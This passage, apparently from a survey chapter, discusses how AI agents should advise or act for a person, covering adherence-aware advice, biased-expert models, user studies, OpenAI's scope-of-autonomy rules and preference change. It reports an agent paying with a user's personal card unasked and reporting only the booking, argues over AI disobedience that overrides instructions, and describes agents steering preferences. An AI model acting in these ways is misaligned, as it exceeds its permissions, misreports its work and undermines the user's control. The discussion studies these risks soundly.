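In the day-trip problem, the person picks sights from a list of 100. She has interests among 20 topics, dislikes high admission prices to some degree, and has 12 hours. About half of the simulated people refused to consider sights more than 500 metres from their current route. The measure was the quality of the trip after a given number of interactions, meaning actions by the person or answers to questions. Over 75 runs, advice did significantly better than every form of pure automation from 18 interactions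 onward, and the hybrid did so from 8. Advice was slower because each trip started empty and the person had to add every sight herself. The hybrid could add sights directly, including those that a person who avoids detours would have turned down.

The inventory problem runs for 50 steps. At each step the person decides how much of three products to make before she knows the demand. Unsold goods cost money to store, and running out drives customers away. The simulated people planned with a single guess about demand, which was too high for optimists and too low for pessimists. These are the average total rewards over 20 runs:

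| Method | Total reward | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Person without help | 123.7 | 11.7 |
| Partial automation | 163.1 | 8.7 |
| Learn first, then automate | 165.6 | 9.0 |
| Advice and automation | 175.0 | 8.3 |
| Advice only | 185.5 | 8.5 |
| Automation that knows the true reward | 187.6 | 7.6 |

Advice achieved 97% of the improvement achieved by an automated system that knew the goal perfectly. De Peuter and Kaski attribute much of the advantage of advice to the person's ability to refuse suggestions. The assistant's guesses about the goal were often somewhat wrong, and in the day-trip problem none of the reward functions it considered matched the true one exactly. The person ignored suggestions based on wrong guesses, while an automated system would have acted on those guesses. Modelling the person's biases also helped. In the day-trip problem, the full method did better than versions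 that assumed everyone or no one avoided detours.

De Peuter and Kaski write in their abstract that combining advice with automation outperforms advice alone. That was true of the day trips, but over the full 50 inventory steps the hybrid earned 10.5 less than advice. The reason may be that a planner can remove a sight from a trip without penalty, while a baker can't undo yesterday's baking. If so, being able to refuse advice matters most when mistakes can't be undone, though the two problems differ in other ways and this is only one comparison.

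The advised person also had to act at all 50 steps, so she did no less work than someone without help. When the simulated person was willing to act only a few times, the best option was to automate from the start without consulting her. An organiser who wants to spend less time on her conference would face the same choice.

The people in both experiments were all simulated, and they followed the same model of behaviour that the assistant used to predict them. Real people will deviate from any such model, and De Peuter and Kaski didn't test what happens then. Advice is safe when people reject bad suggestions, as the simulated people usually did, but De Peuter and Kaski acknowledge that people with other biases might accept them. The hybrid lacks this protection whenever it carries out an action itself, because the person can't stop a bad action.

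### Advice that people follow only some of the time

If a person follows advice only some of the time, the best advice may differ from the best decisions. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022) study this in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, using an MDP in which the person either takes the suggested action or does what she would have done anyway. They call the probability that she takes the suggested action her adherence.

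Suppose a farmhouse outside town is worth 10 to the organiser if she also hires a coach to take the guests there, and 0 if she doesn't. Left to herself, she books a hotel in town worth 6 and never thinks of coaches. The best plan is obviously the farmhouse with a coach. If she follows each suggestion with probability q, independently of the others, recommending that plan is worth

q · (q · 10) + (1 − q) · 6

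If q is 0.8, this is 7.6, which is better than the hotel. If q is 0.5, it is only 5.5, because her guests can't get to the farmhouse half the time she books it. The agent should recommend the farmhouse only if q is above 0.6. Below that, it should recommend the hotel, even though it knows of something better.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet point out an exception. If she follows either all of the advice or none of it, the best decisions are also the best advice. In the example, recommending the farmhouse would then be worth 8 at q = 0.5, since she would never book it without the coach. An agent can therefore make ambitious advice safer by presenting interdependent steps as a package for her to accept or refuse as a whole.

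In *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) also let the assistant stay silent, in which case the person does what she usually does. Each piece of advice carries a fixed penalty for bothering her. They prove that the best assistant speaks only if the value of making its suggestion now and giving the best possible advice from then on exceeds the value of leaving her alone until the end by at least the penalty.

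The assistant should keep quiet when the person is already doing well, or when she is doing badly but is unlikely to listen. If a change of caterer would be worth 10 to her but she would follow the suggestion only one time in twenty, the advice is worth 0.5 on average, so the assistant should not give it if the penalty for speaking is 1. She could set the penalty herself. By solving the problem for a range of penalties, the assistant can also find the moments that matter most, which are those where it still gives advice when the penalty is high.

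When the assistant doesn't know her adherence, it can start by assuming that she follows all advice and lower its estimate when she refuses. This is efficient because more adherence never reduces the best result the two can achieve, so the assumption gives an upper limit on what advice could be worth. But learning takes many repetitions of the same task. With H steps, S states and A actions, the number of repetitions in which the advice falls short of the best by more than an acceptable amount ε can be as high as about H²S²A/ε². For 10 steps, 100 states, 5 actions and an acceptable shortfall of 1 out of a possible 10, this comes to five million conferences. This is a worst-case bound that leaves out constants, but someone who organises one conference a year needs an agent that already knows something about how people take advice.

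In *A Framework for Effective AI Recommendations in Cyber-Physical-Human Systems*, Dave, Bang and Malikopoulos (2024) object that people do more than accept or reject suggestions. They may also reinterpret them, as when the organiser hears "farmhouse" and books a cheaper one with no heating. Dave and colleagues model the person as having a hidden internal state, which includes her trust in the system and her interpretation of the situation. This state can change with every recommendation, and the assistant keeps a belief about it and uses that belief to plan. The model is more realistic, but it also assumes that the person never has information the system lacks and that the system observes the reward after each step. Neither assumption holds when the organiser hasn't said whether she wants low cost or quiet.

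### When the adviser wants something slightly different

So far the adviser has wanted whatever the person wants, even if it didn't know what that was. Economists have studied the opposite case, in which an expert knows what would be best for the person but wants something slightly different. The standard model comes from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), and many lecture courses, including one from MIT OpenCourseWare, teach a version with simple numbers.

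Say the right budget for the venue, m, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, where 1 stands for 10,000 euros. Only the agent knows m. If someone spends y, the organiser's loss is (y − m)². The agent has a bias δ towards spending, so its loss is (y − m − δ)². The organiser knows about the bias but can't check what the agent tells her about m.

If she delegates, the agent spends m + δ, and she loses δ² every time. With a bias of 0.1, that is 0.010, or 1,000 euros too much.

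If she asks for advice, the agent can't simply tell her the right budget. Suppose she believed it. The agent would then add 1,000 euros to every figure to get what it wants. She would see through this and subtract 1,000, the agent would add 2,000, and so on, until the figures meant nothing. Crawford and Sobel showed that the agent can still convey something by being vague: it reveals only which of several intervals m lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in the proof that such equilibria exist and, in a *Corrigendum*, supplied a correct one.)

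With a bias of 0.1 there can be two intervals, which the agent might call "modest" and "generous". Let the boundary be c. She responds to each word with the middle of its interval, so she spends c/2 or (1 + c)/2. When m is exactly at the boundary, the agent must have no reason to prefer either word, which means that its ideal sum lies halfway between the two:

c + 0.1 = (c/2 + (1 + c)/2) / 2

This gives c = 0.3. She spends 1,500 euros when the agent says "modest" and 6,500 when it says "generous". If the right budget is 3,000, the agent prefers 4,000, which is 2,500 away from both, so it gains nothing by lying. An interval of length L contributes L³/12 to her average loss, so the total is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031. Three intervals are impossible because each must be longer than the one before by four times the bias, or 0.4, and lengths of L, L + 0.4 and L + 0.8 add up to more than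 1.

With a bias of 0.3, even two intervals don't fit, so she learns nothing from the agent. She spends 5,000 euros whatever it says and loses 1/12 on average.

| Bias | Loss if she delegates | Loss if she takes advice | Typical error when delegating | Typical error with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.031 | 1,000 euros | 1,760 euros |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.083 | 3,000 euros | 2,890 euros |

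(The typical error is the square root of the average loss.)

So she should delegate to an agent with a small bias and decide for herself when the bias is large. Dessein (2002) concluded more generally in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* that delegation is better unless the conflict of interest is large relative to the person's uncertainty. In the example, advice conveys something only while the bias is below 0.25, and delegation is better up to about 0.29, so the agent's advice is already worthless by the time she should stop delegating. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy*, a later paper on hierarchies, finds cases where advice is better than delegation because it passes through a go-between with the opposite bias.

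Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually makes the person worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. An agent that expects a veto may propose whatever she will accept instead of what it knows to be right, so the veto may deprive her of some good proposals even though it protects her from bad ones. This finding seems to contradict the argument that the power to refuse makes advice safe, but that argument is based on the assumption that a veto doesn't change what the agent proposes.

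She can do better than either option by limiting what she delegates. If an agent with a bias of 0.3 can spend any amount up to 7,000 euros, her average loss falls to 0.054. The agent still overspends by 3,000 euros when the right budget is below 4,000, but when the right budget is higher, the cap keeps spending within 3,000 euros of it, and usually much closer.

For AI agents, the model's weakest assumption is that she knows the size of the agent's bias. Suppose she thinks it is 0.1 with probability 0.75 and 0.6 with probability 0.25. Her average loss from delegating is then 0.75 · 0.01 + 0.25 · 0.36 = 0.0975, which is more than the 0.083 she would lose by ignoring the agent altogether, even though its bias is probably small. The model also covers only a single decision, so it leaves out deposits and later steps that depend on earlier ones. Nor does it account for her time or her wish to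 stay in control.

The model also assumes that the agent can lie without penalty. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, another economic analysis, drops this assumption. If the organiser can check the agent's statements, for example by asking for the venue's written quote, the agent has less room to exaggerate and its advice is more useful.

The basic model also assumes that the expert starts out knowing everything. In *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, a more recent model, the expert chooses what to find out. If it has the authority to decide, it gathers the information that suits itself and acts in its own interest. If it can only advise, the person it advises discounts advice based on such information, which can lead the expert to look for information that is equally useful to both. The basic model therefore leaves out one reason to prefer advice over handing over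 the decision.

Finally, the agent in this model knows what is best for the person, while in an assistance game only the person knows. An organiser and her agent are somewhere in between, because the agent knows more about hotel prices and the organiser knows whether she minds noise.

### What people choose

In *Choose Your Agent*, 243 people played a bargaining game in groups of three. Each player had chips of several colours, and the colours were worth different amounts to different players. They took turns to propose trades, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the others accepted or declined. Everyone played three games and had a different kind of help in each:

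- an adviser that suggested a move, which the player could change or ignore;
- a coach that commented on the move the player had drafted;
- a delegate that made the move itself, with no possibility of a veto.

The same language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, provided all three, and players decided at every turn whether to use it.

Groups with access to the delegate gained the most. In an earlier experiment, groups without AI achieved 54% of the greatest possible gain from trade. Groups with the delegate achieved 8.4 percentage points more than that, groups with the coach 2.6 more and groups with the adviser 0.6 more. Yet when Zhu and colleagues asked people which kind of help they would want next time, 107 chose the adviser, 52 chose no AI, 47 chose the delegate and 37 chose the coach.

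The evidence for the delegate's advantage is weaker than the abstract implies. The gain over groups without AI was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.10). The groups without AI also came from an earlier experiment, so participants were not randomly assigned to play with or without AI. The estimated gain may also be somewhat too high, because it would put groups with the delegate at about 62%, above the 59.5% that all-AI groups reached in simulation.

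Zhu and colleagues attribute the result to a "human filter", in which people with an adviser ignored its suggestions or made them more cautious, which diluted their quality. But 71% of the players who asked for a suggested trade submitted it unchanged, and accepted trades that started with the AI were worth almost as much in adviser games (3.20) as in delegate games (3.29). Trades that people proposed without help differed more, averaging 2.68 in adviser games and 3.11 in delegate games. If these unaided trades had been as good in adviser games as in delegate games, most of the gap in average trade value would have disappeared.

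Zhu and colleagues think the delegate's offers may have improved the market for everyone, including people who didn't use the delegate. They also concede that good bargainers may have been more likely to play for themselves when the alternative was a delegate. Players had 60 seconds per turn, and the model took more than 10 seconds to respond, so people with an adviser had less time to consider its advice.

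The preference for the adviser is less irrational than it may look, because nobody had told the players that the AI bargained better than people. The experiment also favoured delegation by assigning the value of every chip, so nobody had to find out what a player wanted. A user's corrections are more useful when the agent may have misunderstood her wishes. Zhu and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the agent announces an action and carries it out unless the user objects within a set time. They add that a user who feels she has to check every announcement will lose much of the benefit.

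Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) studied advice and delegation in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*. They measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire and gave each person three AI advisers. For every dilemma, one adviser recommended the option that the person's values favoured and argued from those values. Another recommended the same option for reasons the person cared less about. The third argued from the person's values but reached the opposite conclusion. For example, this adviser might tell a participant who valued friendship over achievement to skip a friend's party, because a friendship lasts longer if she doesn't overextend herself.

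After reading the replies to eight dilemmas, participants most often chose to ask the adviser that shared their values but disagreed with their conclusion. They chose it 40% of the time, compared with 31% for the adviser that matched both and 29% for the one that matched only the conclusion. Park and colleagues suggest that people who can still refuse advice may want to hear an alternative. An agent that suggests only what it predicts the organiser would choose may therefore be less welcome as an adviser than its designers expect.

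Participants then decided which adviser, if any, they would use for new tasks, such as replying to a hostile comment, dividing a donation or screening job applicants. They turned down all three advisers in 12% of cases when the adviser would only give advice, and in 38% when it would act for them. The tasks were the same both times, so the difference of 26 percentage points (95% confidence interval 20 to 32) comes from what the adviser was allowed to do. When the adviser would write drafts that participants could edit before sending, they turned down all three in 27% of cases, but this figure is less comparable because the situations were different.

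When participants did let an adviser act, they showed no reliable preference among the three. An adviser that matched both their values and their likely conclusion was no more likely to get permission than one that matched only one of these. However, all the choices were hypothetical, and participants didn't see how the advisers would handle the new tasks, so they had little basis for choosing.

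## Agreeing on the plan and on what the agent may do

Park and colleagues found that many people who would take an AI system's advice refuse to let it act for them. The organiser may find it easier to let the agent act for her if they first agree on what it will do and where it has to stop.

They can settle this by negotiating. Both make and revise proposals, and the agent can object to her requests and offer alternatives, but she decides. The players in the chip-trading game from the previous section each bargained for their own best deal, but the agent here should have no interest of its own, so it loses nothing when she rejects its plan. Negotiation also goes further than clarification. Besides asking what she means by "quiet", the agent can tell her that a quiet hall in May will cost more than she wants to spend and suggest June.

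The idea is older than language models and comes from research on automation in places such as cockpits, where people and machines share a task for hours and the goal can change along the way. A machine that can't represent or change its goals can't help the rest of the team when they have to change theirs.

With hundreds of actions ahead of it, the agent can't discuss them one by one. It can discuss:

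- the goal, such as a conference for 80 people in May;
- the plan, such as a country house with a local firm as caterer;
- the trade-offs, such as paying up to 1,000 euros more for a quieter hall;
- the limits on what it may spend, use and tell other people;
- the events that reopen the agreement, such as a speaker dropping out.

People easily forget to agree on which events the agent must report. An autopilot can compensate for ice on a wing without alerting the crew, who may learn of the problem only when the autopilot can no longer correct for it. Similarly, an agent could keep offsetting price rises by ordering cheaper food, and tell the organiser only when the money has run out. If it has to report when it has spent 80% of the catering budget, she can still make changes.

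### Why not the other plan?

When the agent proposes a plan, the organiser may well ask why it didn't choose a particular alternative. Her question is contrastive, because she wants to know how the two plans compare. To answer it, the agent has to show her what she would lose by switching, which a list of the proposed plan's merits doesn't do.

Suppose she has five wishes, and the agent has found three plans:

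| Plan | Quiet | In May | Under 8,000 euros | Promised caterer | Main speaker can come |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway hotel in May, 6,000 euros | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Country house in May, 11,000 euros | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Country house in June, 7,500 euros | yes | no | yes | yes | no |

The agent proposes the hotel, and she asks why it can't be the country house. It could quote the prices and dates, but it would help her more to know which of her wishes conflict. A set of wishes is in conflict if no available plan meets all of them. The conflict is minimal if dropping any one wish leaves a set that some plan does meet. There are two minimal conflicts here:

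- quiet, in May, and under 8,000 euros;
- quiet, under 8,000 euros, and with the main speaker.

The caterer appears in neither conflict, so breaking that promise would gain her nothing. To meet all her remaining wishes, she has to give up at least one wish from each conflict. Giving up May isn't enough, because the conflict over the speaker remains. Giving up either quiet or the spending limit resolves both, so her real choice is between putting up with the noise and spending 3,000 euros over her limit.

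An agent could find the conflicts by testing every combination of wishes. Five wishes have 31 combinations and 20 wishes have more than a million, but the agent can skip many of them, because adding wishes to a set that already conflicts can't remove the conflict.

The answer depends on how thoroughly the agent searched. If it overlooked a college hall that is quiet, available in May, open to her caterer and costs 7,000 euros, there is no conflict, and she would give something up unnecessarily. The agent should therefore tell her how widely it searched. A language model can also write a plausible reason without having compared any plans. It is safer to have an ordinary planning program find the conflicts, and to use the language model only to translate her question and explain the result.

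### Planning a day out with GPT-3

Negotiating a plan takes information from both sides. Lin, Tomlin and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Oriented Dialogue for Human-AI Collaboration*, built three games to test whether a language model could do this. In one, an assistant helps a user choose three places to visit in a city. The assistant can look up prices, locations and features but doesn't know what the user likes. The user has ten preferences, which the game describes only roughly, for example as a strong dislike or a mild liking.

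Only the assistant can propose an itinerary. The game then shows the user a score for it, with separate figures for each place, the travel time and the budget. The score stands in for a real user's reaction on seeing a plan. The pair should maximise

R(W′; θ) − Σ C(m_t)

where W′ is the itinerary they agree on, θ is what the user wants and C(m_t) is the effort of exchanging message m_t.

Pairs of people reached about 90% of the best possible score in this game. Across all three games, they took a median of just over eight minutes. When 13 people played 77 games with GPT-3 as the assistant, they scored lower than the human pairs even though their conversations were longer. The model often kept making nearly identical proposals, and the researchers told participants to accept the best one they could get.

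GPT-3 tended to ask broad questions, such as whether the user had any other preferences, while human assistants asked questions and made proposals that narrowed the choice. GPT-3 also agreed to one course of action and then proposed another. Better questions alone would not have been enough, because the model also couldn't turn the information it was given into a good plan. When Lin and colleagues gave it complete human conversations with only the final proposal missing, its itineraries were still clearly worse than those of the human pairs.

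GPT-3 is now many generations old, so its scores are only of historical interest. The method is still useful because it separates bad questions from bad planning, but it doesn't test what happens after the agreement, because the game ends when the user accepts the itinerary. The organiser's agent still has to pay deposits and write to speakers, and the plan won't cover every decision along the way.

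### The scope of autonomy in OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is the document in which the company sets out how its models should behave. In the version of 27 October 2025, an assistant that carries out a long task must share a clear scope of autonomy with the user. The scope defines:

- which sub-goals the assistant may pursue;
- which side effects are acceptable, such as money spent or data used, and how to trade them off;
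- when the assistant must pause for clarification or approval.

OpenAI gives this rule its highest level of authority, so neither users nor developers can override it. A product may have a built-in scope. For example, a coding assistant may only be able to change code in certain ways. For other tasks, the assistant can negotiate the scope with the user, much as a consulting firm submits a statement of work. The scope should be narrow, but not so narrow that the user has to confirm trivial actions and gets into the habit of approving everything.

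In OpenAI's example, a user wants a business trip to London from 15 to 18 March and tells the assistant to book everything. The assistant first proposes non-stop flights from San Francisco that arrive on the 15th and return on the 18th, three nights near Canary Wharf, and transfers. It also proposes to spend at most $4,000, pay through the user's saved travel account and finish within 24 hours. The user can correct any of this before the assistant books anything, and can approve all the bookings in one reply instead of one at a time.

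The example also shows how much a short proposal can leave out. The assistant doesn't ask whether the bookings should be refundable, or what to do if a non-stop flight would exceed the budget. Flights from San Francisco to London normally land the next day, so arriving on the 15th means leaving on the 14th. A user who skims the proposal could agree to leave on the 14th without noticing.

OpenAI recommends recording the scope under fixed headings that software can check. For the conference, the record might look like this:

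| Field | Agreed terms |
|---|---|
| allowed_tools | Email, calendar, one booking site |
| latest_time | Friday, 18:00 |
| max_cost | 8,000 euros |
| tool_constraints | No non-refundable payments without approval |
| additional_details | Prefer a quiet hall to a central one; never invent a deadline for a speaker; ask again if the caterer cancels |

Software can block any payment over 8,000 euros even if the agent has misunderstood the limit. It's much harder to write software that detects an invented deadline in an email. The terms the organiser cares about most may therefore end up in the last field, where she has to rely on the agent's judgment.

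Every scope must also have a shutdown timer. When it runs out, the assistant stops until the user confirms a new scope, so an agent she has forgotten about can't keep spending on old instructions. A sudden stop can leave a job half done, so OpenAI wants the assistant to prepare for one before any irreversible step, for instance by documenting what it has done and how to reverse or limit the damage.

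The assistant needs explicit authorisation to start sub-agents, and it must make sure that they keep to the same scope and obey requests to stop. They also need either a shared account or separate shares of the budget. If the conference agent instead gave each of three sub-agents a copy of its 8,000-euro limit, they could spend 24,000 euros between them.

All of this is intended behaviour. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the document a target, usually set up to three months ahead, and acknowledges that OpenAI's released models don't fully meet it. Training can lag behind a new rule, and no training covers every situation. A model can also learn to give the right response for the wrong reason, then fail in a new situation. OpenAI lists respect for scopes of autonomy among the skills that written rules may never fully capture. The rules also change. OpenAI's *Updating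 our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced a revision less than two months after the October version.

### When something happens that nobody foresaw

Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't specify what to do in every situation. Nearly all contracts are incomplete, because covering everything would take more effort than it is worth. Suppose 40 things could go wrong with the conference, each with an independent 1% chance. The chance that at least one of them happens is 33%. If instructions for each took two minutes to write, the organiser would need 80 minutes to cover them all, and something not on her list could still go wrong.

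When a contract doesn't cover a situation, people rely on custom, on what a reasonable person would have meant and, if necessary, on a court. OpenAI similarly compares its own rules to a written constitution, which needs later rulings because it can't anticipate every case, but an agent in the middle of a task can't wait for a ruling.

OpenAI wants an agent to notify the user and seek approval if it can't finish the task within its scope. This works if the user replies in time. Say the hall floods and another venue offers to hold a room until six o'clock for a refundable fee, but the organiser is on a plane and can't reply before then. Under the rule, the agent would have to let the room go.

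She can deal with this by agreeing with the agent beforehand on who decides when something unexpected happens. She might allow the agent, whenever it can't reach her, to take any fully refundable step that costs less than 200 euros and keeps her options open, as long as it reports the step at once. A rule like this covers floods, strikes, illnesses and events that neither of them has thought of.

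### A helpful step outside the limits

The agent may also see a chance to do better by going beyond the agreed scope. OpenAI forbids this without exception, even if it seems to be in the user's best interest. The agent can only point out the opportunity and ask for a wider scope.

An example from Long and Chilton (2026), in *SPEAR*, shows why this makes sense, though it may seem rigid. A user asks an agent to book a flight to a conference. The company's payment account has expired, so the agent pays with the user's personal card, which it finds saved on the booking page, and reports only that it has booked the flight. The user has the flight she wanted but doesn't know she paid for it herself. She authorised a booking, and the agent treated this as permission to choose how to pay.

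If the agent may overstep its limits whenever that would plainly help, the agent has to judge when that is the case. Suppose it is right 95% of the times it oversteps, and that each overstep saves the organiser 500 euros if it is right and costs her 10,000 if it is wrong. She then loses an average of 25 euros each time. If it were right 99% of the time, she would gain an average of 395 euros, so the exception could be worthwhile with a very reliable agent. But she would need a long record of similar decisions to know how reliable her agent is. She also can't use a spending limit to decide how much money to keep in the account if the agent can set that limit aside.

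### An instruction that looks mistaken

Sometimes the instruction itself contains a mistake. If the organiser writes "cancel the rooms for the speakers who are coming", she has probably left out a "not". OpenAI wants the assistant to ask for confirmation in such cases before it does anything costly.

Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, argues that AI teammates should sometimes go further and refuse. The model is a guide dog, which won't lead its handler into the path of a car even when told to go forward. An artificial agent would need five steps to do something similar:

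1. It keeps standing goals in mind, such as the person's safety.
2. It works out what the person wants at the moment.
3. It infers how she plans to get it.
4. It checks whether that plan fits both her current goal and the standing ones.
5. If the plan doesn't fit, it proposes another, asks a question or, if necessary, overrides the instruction.

An agent that infers the plan can object early. A guide robot may find that the next turn is safe but leads to a crossing that its handler can't manage, and suggest another route before they set off. Objecting early matters more in a long task, where questions tend to lose value as the work proceeds.

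Mirsky grades disobedience by how much autonomy the agent has. An agent with a little autonomy can refuse an instruction, and one with more can temporarily take control from the person. An agent with still more can break the constraints it works under, like a warehouse robot that leaves its fenced area to carry explosives away from a fire. OpenAI's rule would forbid this unless the agreed scope allowed it. Mirsky's grades aren't always consistent. At the lowest level with any autonomy, the user is meant to have the final say about corrections, but one example is a grammar checker that changes a legal document after the user has dismissed the suggestion.

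Mirsky supports this with an argument, not an experiment, and attaches conditions. The agent and the people should have fully aligned goals, someone should clearly define where the agent may act on its own, and human designers should keep ultimate control. The first condition is the hardest to meet, because an agent that has misread the goal will disobey for the wrong reasons. Mirsky also warns that someone could exploit an agent's ability to disobey and make it override its own safeguards.

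The guide dog is a persuasive example partly because it disobeys by standing still, which is usually safe. An agent can do much the same by holding back an email and asking about it. If it declines to cancel the rooms until the organiser confirms, she loses a few minutes. If it instead cancels different rooms because it infers that she meant those, she may not find out until the speakers arrive. Refusing is therefore much easier to justify than substituting another action, though it isn't harmless when a deadline is close.

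### When the agent loses the instruction

A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long, the system shortens the text it gives the model, prioritizing the newest and most relevant parts. OpenAI notes that the user may not know that this has happened or which parts the model still receives.

A spending limit from the organiser's first message is among the oldest text in the conversation, and it may look irrelevant during a long exchange about the menu. If the system drops it when it shortens the conversation, the agent can exceed the limit without deciding to disobey, and it can't warn her because it no longer has a limit to compare its spending with. Even a small risk adds up over a long task. If an instruction has a 0.95 probability of surviving each shortening, its probability of surviving ten is only about 0.60.

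The written record can prevent this if it is kept outside the conversation. The software that runs the agent can reinsert the terms each time the conversation is shortened, and the payment program can enforce the spending limit whether or not the model can see it. The shutdown timer also helps if the organiser has to reread the terms before renewing them. A model may still fail to follow an instruction it can see. In the games by Lin and colleagues, GPT-3 ignored statements such as "I cannot make any flights on Friday", even when users repeated them.

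### Turning corrections into rules

The organiser can't write the whole agreement on the first day, but she can add to it as the work proceeds. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DoubleAgents*, built a system that collects rules from a user's corrections. It organises university seminars by writing to speakers, tracking their replies and filling the available dates. It works in a loop:

1. The agent summarises who has replied and which dates are free, and looks for relevant policies. These are rules in plain language, such as giving up on a speaker after three unanswered emails.
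2. It proposes a plan and shows the policy behind it. The user approves or changes the plan, and then the drafts of the emails.
3. The system turns the user's changes into policies and email templates for later use.
4. If a speaker's reply raises something that no policy covers, the agent stops and asks. The system saves the answer for similar cases.

For example, a speaker asks to give her talk by Zoom, which no policy mentions. The user types that Zoom is allowed, and the system adds a rule allowing it for any speaker who asks. Users can also rehearse with language models that play the speakers. A simulated day takes only a minute or two, so users can encounter a late reply or a scheduling conflict before any real email goes out.

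Long and colleagues had ten people schedule four speakers for four dates in two sessions on consecutive days. The participants gave these ratings on a seven-point scale:

| | First rating | Last rating |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on the system | 4.90 | 5.75 |
| Match between its rules and the user's values | 5.50 | 6.12 |
| Effort | 3.20 | 1.88 |
| Comfort with the AI drafting emails | about 5.7 | about 6.8 |
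| Comfort with the AI drafting and sending emails | about 3 | about 4.3 |

The increase in reliance was significant, and the fall in effort just missed significance (p = 0.054). Participants were happy for the system to write emails but far less comfortable letting it send them. Their comfort with the system sending clarification requests on its own didn't change significantly. One participant explained that such emails usually fall outside the plan and the policies.

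The study had no comparison group, so participants may have become more comfortable only because they got used to the task. Their comfort also doesn't show that the rules were good. A separate test measured how well the agent recognised replies that its policies didn't cover. It was right for 93% of 100 test messages, compared with 79% when it was given neither examples nor the policies. This figure counts needless and missed questions equally, although a missed question is worse because the agent then carries on without guidance. In another test, the agent had to pick the policies that applied in 30 scenarios. It scored 0.70, where 1 means picking all the right policies and no wrong ones.

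Two doctoral students also used DoubleAgents for three real events and invited 27 speakers over periods of 4 to 12 days. They approved every action the agent took. Both had rehearsed with simulated versions of the candidates, but the real speakers still did things the students hadn't anticipated. The students had to keep adjusting the policies and the tone of the emails.

### How often people want to be asked

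One organiser may insist on approving every email her agent sends, while another may feel that this defeats the purpose of having an agent. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) test whether agents can pick up such differences in *PrefIx*. They define 31 preference settings in 14 areas, including how often an agent should ask for confirmation and how it should handle errors. A language model plays a user with one of these settings and reveals it only through the way it talks. For example, a user who likes a fast pace might describe the whole task in one short message.

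The agent has to call a tool whenever it explains something or asks for confirmation, just as it does when it looks up data. This leaves a record that Li and colleagues can compare with what the simulated user would have wanted. Language models then judge each conversation on seven aspects, such as efficiency and the timing of the agent's initiatives. The average scores, from 1 to 5, were:

| Model | Without adaptation | With adaptation | Gain |
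|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.75 | 4.19 | 11.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.57 | 3.70 | 3.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.18 | 3.55 | 11.4% |
| Kimi K2 | 3.67 | 3.80 | 3.6% |

All four models improved by 0.13 to 0.44 points, though newer versions have since replaced them. The judges' scores correlated moderately to strongly with human ratings (0.52 to 0.78). But a language model also played every user, so the experiment mainly shows that one model can pick up hints from another. Hints from real users may be harder to interpret, since someone who writes a short message may just be in a hurry.

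If the organiser impatiently approves 20 harmless requests, an agent that adapts in this way could also draw the dangerous conclusion that she doesn't want to be asked about the next step, a non-refundable deposit. It would be safer for the agent to use her habits only to decide how often to ask about steps that are easy to undo, and to follow the agreement for the rest.

### Agreements that outlast their reasons

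Long and Chilton argue in their position paper that alignment continues for as long as someone uses the agent, although developers often treat it as something to finish before they release a model. The user and the agent have to agree on what she wants, when it should act or ask, and how to tell whether it has succeeded. Over time, the agent also adapts to her, and she adjusts her expectations of it.

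Their examples show how a temporary agreement can become permanent. In one, a user planning a trip tells the agent that a more distant airport is fine if it saves at least $100. After she accepts a few such flights, the agent may keep offering them even once a short journey to the airport matters more to her. In another, she lets the agent use her personal card "this time" because the company account is unavailable. The agent suggests the card again on later trips, and she ends up regularly paying upfront and claiming the money back.

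The Zoom rule in DoubleAgents could cause the same trouble. The user gave permission to one speaker, and the system extended it to all of them. The system then doesn't have to check with the user when another speaker asks, but the user may have made the exception only because the first speaker was hard to get. Long and Chilton suggest that the agent ask whether a trade-off should apply to future trips, or point out that the company account is available again.

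These questions interrupt the user too. The organiser could avoid most of them by giving each exception an end date when she grants it, so that it lapses unless she renews it. If the agent instead waits for her to object, it may take her silence as agreement, when she may be accepting its suggestion only because that takes less work than changing it.

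## When the agent's actions change what the person wants

Giving each exception an end date helps when the organiser's wishes change but her agreement with the agent stays the same. What the agent should do is less clear when its own work has changed her wishes.

Suppose that in January she would have refused to hold the conference in a motorway hotel with sponsors' stands in the foyer. In March, after eight weeks of work, the agent proposes exactly that and she approves. At least four things could explain it:

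- She learned a fact. She had assumed that the stands would block the only step-free entrance, and they won't.
- She formed a preference for the first time. She would have said no to sponsors out of habit, but when she saw that their money would let students attend free, she found that she cared about this.
- She changed her mind. She used to think that sponsors had no place at a scholarly meeting, talked it over with two speakers, and decided that she had been too strict.
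- The agent steered her. It showed her plans without sponsors only in ugly halls, and raised the subject every few days until she gave in.

In the first case only her beliefs have changed, while in the second and third her wishes have changed too, for reasons she could explain and defend. One test for steering is whether she would still approve of the change if she knew how the agent had influenced her. The cases overlap, though, because an agent can also steer someone by choosing which true facts to mention.

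A long task gives all four more time to happen. Prices rise, speakers drop out, and the organiser learns what running a conference involves. Her own decisions can also change what she wants. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research showing that people come to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their preferences were weak. People also persist with failing plans because they have already invested in them. An organiser who was unsure about a hotel may like it more once she has picked it, and more still once she has paid the deposit.

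The agent's questions can also affect what the person wants. In a well-known experiment, people judged a medical treatment more favourably when they heard how many patients survive than when they heard how many die, although the figures were equivalent. If the agent asks whether she would accept a sponsor so that students can come free, it draws her attention to one trade-off among many. Li and colleagues found no such effect after their five-minute interviews, but an agent may ask her questions for weeks.

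### A reward function that can change

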